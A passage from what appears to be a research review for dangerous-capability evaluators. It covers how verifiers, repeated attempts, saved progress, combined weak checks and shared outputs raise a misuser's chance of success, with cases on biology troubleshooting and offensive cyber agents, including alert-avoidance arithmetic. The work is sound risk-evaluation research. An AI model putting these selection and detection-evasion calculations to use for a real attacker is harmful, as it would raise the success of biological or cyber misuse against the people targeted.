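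*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that extra judges lower the ceiling exactly when they multiply the false-accept rate by more than the true-accept rate. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to a majority of nine multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.052 and of correct answers by 1.026. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling and the measured success barely moved. On GPQA's science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the rate for correct ones. Success rose by 1.2 points with four outputs per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

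Repeating a judgement can help, as Kwok and colleagues found, but it mostly removes random error and leaves the errors that the judgements share. Misusers gain more from a different source of evidence, such as a textbook, a simulation or a measurement. An evaluator who has tested only panels of language models can therefore conclude little about a misuser who has such a source.

### Acting on the top score

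Many checks give a score instead of a verdict, so the misuser can either accept every output above a threshold or act on the one with the highest score. A threshold limits the success rate to the average precision of the outputs above it. If the misuser acts on the highest-scoring output, the success rate approaches the precision at the top of the scale, which may be higher or lower than that average.

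*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that picking the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a method that Saad-Falcon and colleagues developed to combine many weak checks into one score, did better than using a judge on one benchmark and worse on another. On MATH-500, picking by Weaver score succeeded 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of answers, while accepting answers by judge vote succeeded about 81% of the time. On GPQA, picking by Weaver score succeeded about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

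Dorner and colleagues find that accept-or-reject does better than taking the top score for the same computing budget, but both converge to the same success rate as the budget grows without limit. They derive this from the check's ROC curve, which plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate as the threshold changes, and confirm it on two sets of mathematics problems.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested three fixed thresholds on software repair and counted a task as failed if no patch cleared the threshold. With 16 patches, picking the top score beat each threshold by at least 4.4 points. This seems to conflict with the preceding argument, but someone free to adjust the threshold can raise it when they have many outputs and lower it when they have few. The paper's planning method, which could select one of these thresholds or none, used no check with one patch, a lenient threshold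 with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

A large supply of outputs therefore lets a misuser apply a stricter standard. Suppose a judge's usual threshold gives t = 90% and f = 10%, a ratio of 9, while a much stricter threshold gives t = 20% and f = 0.2%, a ratio of 100. At p = 5%, moving to the stricter threshold raises the ceiling from 32% to 84%. The evaluator should look for the highest ratio at any threshold the misuser has enough outputs to use, because the ratio at the usual threshold may greatly understate what the check can do.

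### Measuring the rates on a pilot

To estimate t and f, the evaluator draws a pilot set of outputs for each task, has them graded against the answer key and runs the check on each one. The share of correct outputs that the check accepts estimates t, and the share of wrong outputs it accepts estimates f. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* typically uses pilots of 8 to 64 outputs per task. At p = 5%, even 64 outputs include only about three correct ones, too few to estimate t for a single task. Fitting a distribution of rates across tasks, like the beta-binomial fit for single-attempt success, lets the evaluator use data from the other tasks when estimating each task's rates.

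Calculating one t and one f from the pooled outputs of all tasks can be badly misleading. Suppose a check accepts 10% of wrong outputs overall, with p = 5% and t = 90% on every task. The pooled calculation gives a ceiling of 32%. If the check accepts every wrong output on one task in ten and none on the others, however, the ceiling is about 5% on those tasks and 100% on the rest, for an average of 90%. When p and t are the same on every task, spread in f can only raise the average ceiling, so pooling understates the misuser's capability. Real checks can be this uneven. On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, the false-accept rate of the public tests was zero for most tasks and high for a few.

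Pooling can also overestimate the gain. On GPQA, it predicted that nine judge calls would raise success by 10.0 points with 64 answers per question, but the real gain was 4.8. Both of the judges' rates varied with question difficulty, and pooling hid this. Applying the formula to each pilot task's own answers and verdicts, then averaging the results, predicted a gain of 4.6 points.

True-accept rates may be just as uneven. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests checks that language models write for AI agent tasks. In one batch of 222 checks, about a third rejected every output on their task, correct or not, and those checks accounted for more than 93% of all false rejections. On those tasks, drawing more outputs would not help a misuser whose correct outputs keep getting rejected, although a pooled t would suggest that it would.

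The evaluator should run the pilot with the model and the exact check that the claim is about. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that two configurations of the same checking software disagreed on 49.9% of cases. Changing the model also changes the check's error rates. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one at the same threshold. Resetting the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed removed the difference, but unit tests have no threshold to reset. If the misuser might combine checks, the pilot should include at least two verdicts on each output, which Han shows is enough to estimate how strongly the errors are correlated.

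Overestimating f could lead an evaluator to claim wrongly that no available check is good enough. If a check accepts ten of 100 wrong outputs, its ratio appears to be at most 10. But the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 5% to 18%, and at the lower end the ratio could be as high as 20, which is just enough for even odds. If the check accepts none of the 100, the data put no upper limit on the ratio. The evaluator should therefore calculate the ceiling from the lowest plausible f and the highest plausible t, and collect more wrong outputs if the result is too close to the limit.

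## When selection becomes cheap

A misuser with an accurate check may still have the resources to run it only a few times. If each check comes to take fewer resources, the misuser can succeed far more often, even though the model's single-attempt and any-of-k success rates haven't changed. A conclusion that depends on selection being limited to a few checks can therefore become outdated without any change to the model.

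### The price of a check

Suppose a model is right 5% of the time, a misuser has $20,000, and a reliable check costs $5,000. The misuser can check four outputs, so their chance of finding a correct one is the any-of-4 success rate, 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If each check costs $500, they can check 40 outputs, and the chance rises to 87%. The same arithmetic applies to trials, as long as the misuser can tell whether a trial worked.

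An evaluator can also work backwards from the chance of success to the cost of a check. This misuser needs 14 checks for an even chance of success, so a claim that they will probably fail holds only while a reliable check costs more than about $1,400.

A misuser can often choose how thorough a check to buy. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI to discover knowledge, models this choice with a false-accept rate that falls as spending per candidate rises. Suppose a $100 check accepts every correct output and 10% of wrong ones, and each doubling of the price halves the false-accept rate. The misuser spends the $20,000 on checks and acts on one accepted output. They succeed 34% of the time with 200 checks at $100, because most accepted outputs are wrong, and 18% of the time with four checks at $5,000, because usually none of the four outputs is correct. With 40 checks at $500, they succeed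 68% of the time. An evaluator who considers only the most careful check may therefore greatly underestimate the misuser's chance of success.

Language models can already judge outputs cheaply. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report that a single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, while choosing among eight software patches with one model vote per pair solved 75.5% at a cost of $0.97 per task. With three votes per pair, success rose to 76.2% and the cost to $1.10.

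### The risk of a failed trial

A failed trial may use up materials that the misuser can't replace, injure them or attract attention. Suppose each failure ends the whole effort with probability d. The misuser reaches a second trial only if the first one fails without ending the effort, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the same is true of every later trial. Adding up the chances of success over all possible trials gives

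eventual success = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

At p = 5%, this is 34% if d is 10% and 84% if d is 1%. The table also includes the limit on how many trials the misuser can run.

| Trials the budget allows | No risk of ending the effort | d = 1% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5% | 18% | 16% |
| 40 | 87% | 77% | 34% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 84% | 34% |

The risk per trial hardly matters to someone who can run only four trials, but for someone who can run 40, cutting it from 10% to 1% more than doubles the chance of success. A method that reduces the resources each trial takes without reducing its risk may therefore help much less than the savings suggest. A private simulation reduces both, since failures go unseen and destroy nothing.

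The formula equals the precision ceiling for a check that accepts every correct output and a share d of wrong ones. An evaluator can therefore use the table of required ratios from the previous section, with 1/d as the ratio. At p = 5%, the misuser has an even chance of success when d is about 5.3%.

A constant d is a simplification. If suspicion builds, the tenth failure may be much more dangerous to the misuser than the first. Time can also limit the number of trials. If each takes a month, two years allow 24 trials and a 71% chance of success. A larger budget raises that chance only if the misuser can run several trials at once, which may make them easier to notice.

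### Checking one step at a time

Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt gets all five right 3.1% of the time, and at least one of ten complete attempts succeeds 27% of the time. If the misuser can instead check each step and try it up to ten times before moving on, they succeed 99.5% of the time, or (1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵. They also need only about ten tries at individual steps on average, compared with 50 for ten complete attempts.

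An evaluator who measured only complete attempts would report a ceiling of 27% for ten attempts, which is far too low for this misuser. Even a misuser who can check their progress only after the second step and at the end succeeds 70% of the time, if they can try each part ten times.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse how much this matters for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They consider a task with k steps, each with the same small chance p of success, and count every try at a step as one attempt. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly B × pᵏ. If it keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)ᵏ ÷ k!. While success is rare, doubling the number of attempts on a four-step task therefore doubles the chance of finishing in the first case and multiplies it by 16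 in the second.

They apply this to one of Phuong and colleagues' milestone tests, in which two Gemini models each made ten attempts at each of four stages, starting from prepared points, and failed every time. For each model, the 40 failures are compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every stage. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is about one in 16,600. If every failure erases all progress, the results therefore support a claim that the risk is below 1% for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the model keeps its progress, the four successes don't have to be consecutive, and the results support that claim for only ten attempts.

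The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that the risk of completing a four-step task within a million attempts is at most one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed test runs if every failure erased all progress, but about 16 million if the agent kept its progress after each step.

Many real tasks let someone save progress at some steps and not others. With a large enough budget, an agent will almost certainly get through the short stretches between checkpoints, so the longest stretches determine the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that, to use as few test runs as possible, an evaluator should concentrate them on the steps in those longest stretches. The evaluator therefore needs to find out which intermediate results the misuser could check and keep before designing the test.

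These calculations assume that the agent can't skip a step or take another route, and that its chance of success at a step never exceeds the chance measured from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened before. The second assumption fails if something hidden affects a whole series of attempts. Suppose a model understands a task 10% of the time, and gets every step right when it does and every step wrong when it doesn't. Fresh tests of each step would show 10% success. Multiplying the results for two steps would give 1%, but the model would complete both steps 10% of the time.

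Agents already use saved progress in ordinary software tasks. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that trains agents to operate desktop and web programs. When an agent fails a task, the system can save the state of the software at the last milestone that passed a check and resume later attempts from there. It also keeps procedures that worked and reuses them.

Physical work often can't be copied and restored exactly, as software can. Someone who spoils a batch of material at the fourth step may have to start over, even if they know the first three steps were right.

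Intermediate checks also have to be accurate, because an undetected mistake can ruin everything that follows. If each check in the five-step example accepts 10% of wrong steps, success falls from 99.5% to 62%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that the overall chance of failure is at most the sum of the chances of failure at each step, even when earlier steps affect later ones. Longer tasks need more accurate checks to keep this bound low.

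In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) study how such errors affect the resources an agent needs, including on tasks where a wrong step leaves no later sign of the mistake. On these tasks, an agent with no feedback about correctness needs more model calls per step as the number of steps grows, while perfect checks remove that growth. They also calculate how often an agent should check its work, since frequent checks use more resources but infrequent ones mean redoing more steps after a mistake. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, their forecasts identified the interval that used the fewest resources overall for each amount of resources per check that they tried.

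### Tests and simulations

A program that tests outputs automatically can replace expensive trials. Brown and colleagues studied five tasks, three of which came with such a checker, so extra samples could directly increase the number of problems solved. The other two, both sets of mathematics problems, had no checker.

An imperfect simulation can still save a lot of money. Suppose 5% of outputs are correct, and a misuser can afford only four real trials but can run 100 outputs through a simulation that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. About 14 will pass, and each of those has a 32% chance of being correct. Testing four of them gives a 79% chance of at least one success, compared with 18.5% without the simulation. Reaching 79% without it would take about 30 trials.

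This calculation assumes that the simulation's errors are independent. If the simulation leaves out something important, the outputs it wrongly accepts may all have the same flaw. For example, a bridge simulation that leaves out wind will pass every design that fails only in wind, and sampling more designs will produce more of them. Real trials of the designs that pass may then all fail for the same reason.

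Outputs that pass only after many attempts are also less reliable, as Stroebl and colleagues found for programs. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts reviewed a sample of the passing answers. Language-model judges underestimated how often the automatic check was wrong.

Some simulations also require expertise to set up and interpret. A novice may need months of study before they can run a check that takes an expert $10 of computer time. A novice could ask a language model to write the check, but model-written checks can fail in ways a novice wouldn't notice, such as by rejecting every output. The evaluator should therefore estimate the time and money the assumed actor would need, including for any training or help.

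### Combining weak checks

Someone with no reliable way to check outputs may be able to build a fairly good one by combining many poor ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did this with Weaver, which combined 33 publicly available reward models and language-model judges in their main experiments.

Averaging the scores of many such models works poorly because some are much less accurate than others. Giving the better ones more weight helps, but identifying them normally takes many questions with known answers. Weaver estimates each model's accuracy mainly from how often it agrees with the others. If two models agree with each other much more often than chance and a third agrees with neither, the third is probably less informative.

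Weaver first converts each model's scores into accept or reject verdicts and discards models that seem uninformative. It then estimates the models' accuracy rates from how often each pair agrees, assuming that their errors are independent given whether the answer is correct. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to combine the verdicts into a probability that each answer is correct, and picks the answer with the highest probability. It needs labels for only about 1% of the test set, typically five to ten questions, which it uses to estimate how often answers are correct overall.

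Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The average results were:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average score of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Any of the 100 answers | 91.9% |

Weaver's selection efficiency was 82%, compared with 16% for majority voting. An evaluator who had tested only voting or a simple average of reward models would have concluded that most of the any-of-100 success was unattainable.

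Running 33 models on every answer takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a single model with about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. On GPQA's science questions, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and could run on one graphics processor. They report saving up to 99.97% of the computation, although their totals for each question, 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations), imply about 97%. Either way, one group can do the heavy computation needed to build the full combination, and others can then run the small model.

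*FUSE* (2026) needs no labelled examples. It adjusts the models' scores to fit a weaker assumption about independence, and reports results competitive with methods that use labels. A misuser without an answer key could in principle use the same approach.

These results may not carry over to long or specialised procedures. Three of the four question sets are multiple choice, so, as with Liu's panel, some of the improvement may come from judges that could answer the questions themselves. Adding more judges also brought diminishing gains, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver performed poorly on an especially difficult set of competition problems because few of the sampled answers were correct. The same may happen with dangerous questions that a model rarely gets right.

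### Selection during training

Developers can also select outputs before a misuser asks anything. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces several solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes solutions like those that passed more likely. The user then benefits from those checks in a single answer, without having to choose among outputs.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, measured this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The figures for the trained model are averages over three training runs.

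| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% |

After training, the model succeeded on a single attempt slightly more often than it had within four attempts before training. Its success rate within 256 attempts fell slightly, by about as much as results vary between training runs. Training meant the model needed far fewer attempts to find solutions it could already find.

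A wide gap between single-attempt and any-of-k success may show what a later version of the model could do in one attempt. If a safety claim relies on users being unable to find the correct output, more training could undermine it even if any-of-k success stays the same. Anyone with the model's weights and enough checkable problems could do this training.

Training can make a model lose some rare correct solutions. Zhou's training used groups of eight solutions, and if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight will fail in 92% of groups. Those groups provide almost nothing to reinforce. Training on other problems also makes the model's answers less varied, so the rare correct ones may stop appearing. On problems that the original model solved less than 10% of the time but had a reasonable chance of solving within 256 attempts, the rate of getting at least one correct solution in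 that many attempts fell by 39 percentage points.

Developers may be able to avoid much of this loss. Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems where none of eight samples from the original model was correct. Single-attempt success on Omni-MATH rose to 29.0% and any-of-256 success to 73.0%. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) instead describes training that rewards a model when at least one of several attempts is correct. A later version of a model could therefore exceed an earlier version's any-of-k result.

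This kind of training needs a way to check solutions, and a dangerous subject may not have one. Progress on mathematics might improve a model's reasoning in other subjects, but Zhou's experiments, which cover one model family and two sets of mathematics problems, don't test that. The evaluator needs to repeat the measurements after further training.

### Sharing an output that worked

Suppose 100 people each try one output that has a 5% chance of success. An evaluator who considers them separately will report a 5% success rate. But there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them succeeds, and if that person shares the output, the other 99 no longer need to select anything. The relevant number of trials is then the group's total.

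People who share an answer can also split the cost of checking it. If 50 people split a $5,000 expert check, each pays $100. The expert doesn't have to repeat the work when somebody else wants the same answer.

Readers still have to decide whether to believe a report that an output worked. If everyone who succeeds reports it truthfully, and one in twenty of those who fail also claims success, the group of 100 will produce about five true reports and five false ones. A reader who picks a report at random then has about an even chance of getting a correct output, roughly ten times the chance from picking one of the original outputs. Several independent reports about the same output would be more convincing.

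A correct set of instructions may not work for everyone, because the first person to use it may have had skills or equipment that others lack. Public sharing also gives platforms and investigators a chance to notice it. Evaluators should therefore consider whether the assumed actor belongs to a group that could share results privately.

Once a verified output is public, people can obtain it without the model. The model's measured uplift on that question may then fall, even though the model first made the output available. An evaluator who updates the baseline should keep the earlier result, or the harm from that first release will disappear from the record.

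### Combining and revising outputs

The any-of-k success rate is an upper bound only for someone who uses one of the k outputs unchanged. Suppose an answer has two parts and the model gets each right 20% of the time, independently. A single output is then completely right 4% of the time, and at least one of ten outputs is completely right 34% of the time. Someone who can recognise each correct part and combine them succeeds 80% of the time with ten outputs, because the two parts can come from different outputs.

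*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) tested whether a small Qwen model could do something similar. The model read four candidate solutions to a competition mathematics problem and wrote a new answer. In a control condition, it solved the problem again without seeing the candidates.

When all four candidates were wrong, and any-of-4 success was therefore zero, the model still reached the right answer 15.5% of the time. It succeeded 27.7% of the time when it started from scratch, so the wrong candidates lowered its accuracy on average. Its successes may have come from solving the problem again rather than combining useful parts of the candidates. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered its accuracy, so part of the harm may come from the extra text itself.

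Candidates did help when at least two of the four were correct. By combining them, the model then succeeded 88.7% of the time, compared with 59.7% when it started from scratch. Choosing the most common answer succeeded 96.0% of the time and required no further model call, though its advantage over combining wasn't statistically significant.

Farmanfarmaian also built a task in which the answer was the sum of two numbers, each supplied by a different wrong candidate. The model got 76.7% of these right when it read the candidates and none when it didn't. Combining can work when the outputs contain the missing pieces, but the results on ordinary problems give little sign that this happened often. Those results come from one small model and 60 problems, and only about 20 problems affected the statistical test for the all-wrong sets. Developers can train models specifically to combine answers,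 as in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* and *The Majority is not always right* (2025), so results from a small model without that training may greatly understate what is possible.

Later attempts can also improve because the misuser or the model learns from earlier failures. Suppose the first trial has a 5% chance of working, and the misuser learns enough from each failure to raise the next trial's chance by five percentage points. The chance that at least one of four trials works is then 42%, compared with 18.5% if the misuser learns nothing. An evaluator who measured the 5% perfectly could still underestimate the risk, because independent samples don't measure this learning.

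A misuser can't always learn from a failure. An error message that identifies a faulty line is much more useful than an experiment that produces nothing. A misuser who guesses the wrong cause may change a part that was correct and make the next attempt worse.

To measure this, the evaluator can let the model or a test participant revise an output after each failure, using only the feedback the assumed misuser would receive. A comparison group should get the same number of independent attempts. If revision succeeds more often, the evaluator should use the revision results for a misuser who could get that feedback, even if they exceed the any-of-k estimate.

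## Two cases: biology questions and computer security tasks

In a common computer security exercise, the attacker must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Finding the string proves that the attack worked. A novice with eight explanations of why a laboratory procedure failed has no such proof for any of them. The same number of samples can therefore add a great deal in computer security and almost nothing in biology.

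OpenAI measured repeated sampling in both fields for its August 2025 release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, so no provider can limit how many samples someone with a copy draws. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Newer models have made the scores out of date, but how they changed with the number of samples, k, is still informative.

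### Voting on biology questions

Wallace and colleagues used a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers learn from each other and seldom write down. Finding some of the answers may require tracking down a paper's author or knowing people in the field. The researchers had the model answer each question k times independently and took the most common answer. Raising k did not improve the score.

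A flat voting curve can arise in two very different ways. In one, a model that scores, for example, 60% on a single attempt always answers the same 60 questions in every 100 correctly and always gets the other 40 wrong. Voting then changes nothing, and even a perfect check wouldn't help, because the model never produces a correct answer to any of those 40 questions.

The model might instead be right 80% of the time on 60 of the questions and 30% of the time on the other 40, where it prefers one particular wrong option. Its average is again 60%. Voting gains 12 points on the 60 questions and loses 12 on the 40, so the vote also scores 60%. With ten attempts per question, though, about 99% of the questions would get at least one correct answer, which someone with a good check could find.

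An evaluator can't tell these cases apart from the voting curve, but can do so by counting the correct answers to each question and allowing for guessing. OpenAI's result therefore suggests that a misuser who can only pick the most common answer gains nothing from repeated sampling on questions like these. It doesn't set an upper bound on the gain for someone with a better way to check answers.

### What an expert or a laboratory could add

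An internet search would probably be a poor way to check answers to many such questions. For another of the tests, TroubleshootingBench, people with doctorates in biology wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory that can't be found online. They then introduced an error into a step and described the result. The final set has 52 procedures with three questions each. If the dangerous questions resemble these, a novice who wanted to check an answer would need to find someone who has done similar work.

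Even an expert may not reliably pick out the correct output. On the tacit-knowledge test, the most common answer among experts was right 80% of the time. On an open-ended test of finding errors in procedures, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54%, and on a virology troubleshooting test that included images, experts averaged 22%. Recognising a correct answer is usually easier than producing one, so these scores probably understate how well experts would choose among outputs. But an evaluator shouldn't assume that any biologist could pick out the right answer. A selection test should include experts from the exact specialty, and until there is such a test, any-of-k success is the only safe upper bound.

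A laboratory trial can give stronger evidence, but only if the person can carry out the procedure. Suppose one of ten suggested procedures is correct, and a novice who follows a correct procedure makes it work one time in five. Trying each suggestion once takes ten trials and succeeds 20% of the time. Trying each up to five times raises the chance to 67%, but may take 50 trials, which is nearly a year at one trial a week. The novice also can't rule out a suggestion after one failure, because even the correct one fails four times out of five.

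### A trial of the whole chain

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested 153 people with little laboratory experience over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

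This is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but there were so few completions that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the data, they chose to pool results from five tasks, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. People with models did get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

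The trial also measured much more than selection. Participants had to work out what to ask, decide which answers to trust, identify the right materials, do the work by hand and interpret the results. Suppose the models had raised the chance of choosing correct instructions from 20% to 60%, but participants could carry out correct instructions only 10% of the time. Completion would have risen from 2% to 6%, or from one or two people in each group to four or five. A trial of this size would probably have missed that difference, even though participants chose correct instructions three times as often. A trial could also find uplift without any improvement in selection, for example if a model taught people better technique.

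Some of the detailed results come closer to testing selection. In the cloning task, participants had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and the models often suggested the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first requests sooner than those without, but both groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate. This fits with novices being unable to tell which suggestions were wrong, although correct suggestions may just have been rare.

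Participants with models had plenty of opportunity to sample, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the study. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. But the researchers didn't assign how much each person used the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

The participants could also make unlimited attempts, and in the cloning task they could have DNA samples sequenced within 24 hours. That gave them an accurate check on one step, but few completed the task. Learning that an attempt has failed doesn't necessarily tell someone how to make a better one. The researchers caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models, tools and users' skills keep improving.

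### Telling the model when it is right

Few people asking biology questions have anyone to tell them whether an answer is correct, while security tasks often provide this feedback automatically. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much this feedback helps. They let six models submit answers repeatedly within a run. After each submission, they told the model whether the answer was correct in one condition, and only that it had been saved in the other.

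On the Humanity's Last Exam questions that aren't multiple-choice, repeated submission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks. It likely helped on the exam questions in part because a model told that its answer is wrong keeps searching, when it might otherwise have settled on that answer.

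Even the 9.3 points may be more than a user would gain, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. When they scored only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't fall, because models that found a correct answer kept it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

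Telling the model when it is right on a biology question supplies a check that the misuser lacks, but withholding that information on a security task can understate the risk. In the security tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, models learned when they had succeeded.

### How many attempts a security task allows

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that many security tasks provide a strong check, since an attacker who gains access or recovers hidden text can see that the attack worked. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the goal is to find a hidden string, called the flag. For someone who can make k attempts at such a challenge, selected success is practically the same as any-of-k success.

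The benefit of repeated sampling then depends on how many attempts the target allows. An attacker examining a program on their own computer can start again after every failure, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. In their analysis, Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt at targets that can't be reset, which they call *stateful*. This limit may be too strict for an attacker who doesn't care which system they get into, because they can try others after a failure. The evaluator should estimate the number of attempts across all the targets the actor would accept.

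Published evaluations have used very different values of k. According to Wei and colleagues, the benchmark Cybench used 3, a joint UK and US government report on OpenAI's o1 used 10, OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini used 12, and Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 30. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would score 14%, 40%, 46% and 79% at these values. Comparing the published figures without adjusting for k could make one of two equally capable models look several times more capable than the other.

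### OpenAI's estimate of 367 attempts

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. (A caption in the paper also gives hundreds of attempts as the number needed for 50%, so the intended target isn't entirely clear.) They also had the model propose several next actions at each step and choose the best, but this produced only minor gains. The flag can show which complete attempt succeeded, but the model has to choose each action using only its own judgement.

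The number 367 comes from fitting this formula to the measured scores:

any-of-k success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

With α equal to one, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts with the same chance of success. A smaller α makes success rise more slowly. The researchers say α captures correlation between attempts, but it probably also reflects differences in difficulty between challenges. They call the method naive, and its predictions depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose a model solves 10% of challenges in one attempt and 30% within 12. OpenAI's formula then predicts 75% after about 190 attempts, while a beta-binomial curve through the same two points takes tens of thousands of attempts to reach 75%. Neither curve allows for challenges that the model can never solve.

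Wallace and colleagues judged that hundreds of attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced actor working in a sandbox (an isolated copy of a system), but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unseen on a live system. If each attempt has a 1% chance of alerting the defenders, 367 attempts will alert them at least once 97% of the time. The chance per attempt would have to be below about 0.2% for the actor to have even odds of staying unseen. The judgement is therefore plausible for a monitored system, but it offers little reassurance about an unmonitored one.

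### Attacks on practice networks

If misusers are deterred only because a model needs hundreds of attempts, that deterrent disappears if a later model needs only two or three. Wallace and colleagues also tested models on five practice networks, or *cyber ranges*, where an attack takes a sequence of steps. Every model, including OpenAI's o3, scored zero unless it received hints.

By April 2026, a model could finish a long attack on a different range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests of an Anthropic model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version,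 of the same model completed it in six of ten attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

These are estimates of single-attempt success. If attempts are independent, a 30% rate would give a 66% chance of at least one success in three attempts, and a 60% rate would give 94%. With only ten attempts, however, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the later one, so the results on the first range alone don't establish that the later checkpoint is better. Its success on the second range makes an improvement more likely.

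An attempt at a range is much longer than one at a typical challenge, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview needs about a hundredth as many attempts as gpt-oss. A long attempt also lets the model build on what it has done. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed number of tokens among several shorter runs helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment. An evaluator who makes many short attempts at such a task may therefore miss what a single long one could achieve.

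The ranges are also easier than many real targets. They have no active defenders, and the model isn't penalised for triggering alerts and starts with network access. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ended the attack. Only 19% of attacks would get through all the steps without an alarm. If alarms were unrelated to the model's chance of success, a model that otherwise succeeded 30% of the time would succeed about 6% of the time. AISI concludes that it can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and plans to build ranges with defences. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, also argue that tests now probably need active defenders. They note that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

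### Reports of software flaws

Searching for software flaws falls between the other two cases. A model can read code and describe a security flaw convincingly, but someone has to read the description carefully or build a working demonstration to confirm that the flaw exists.

Heelan (2025), a security researcher, describes an early example in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had already found a flaw in a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He ran o3 100 times on the relevant code, about 3,300 lines, to see how often it would find the same flaw. He reports that o3 found it in eight runs, that 66 runs ended with no flaw reported, and that the other 28 reports were false.

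These three counts add up to 102, not the stated total of 100 runs. If the counts are right, eight of 36 reports were true, a precision of 22%. If there were 100 runs and 26 false reports, precision was 24%. The difference is small, but an evaluator should check whether one run can produce more than one report before calculating precision.

Single-attempt success was about 8%. Ignoring the runs that reported no flaw raises the share of correct outputs to 22%, so whether o3 reported a flaw was a useful signal for selecting outputs. As a check, this signal accepted every correct output and about 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of 3.4. A majority vote over all the runs would have been useless because the most common conclusion was that the code had no flaw.

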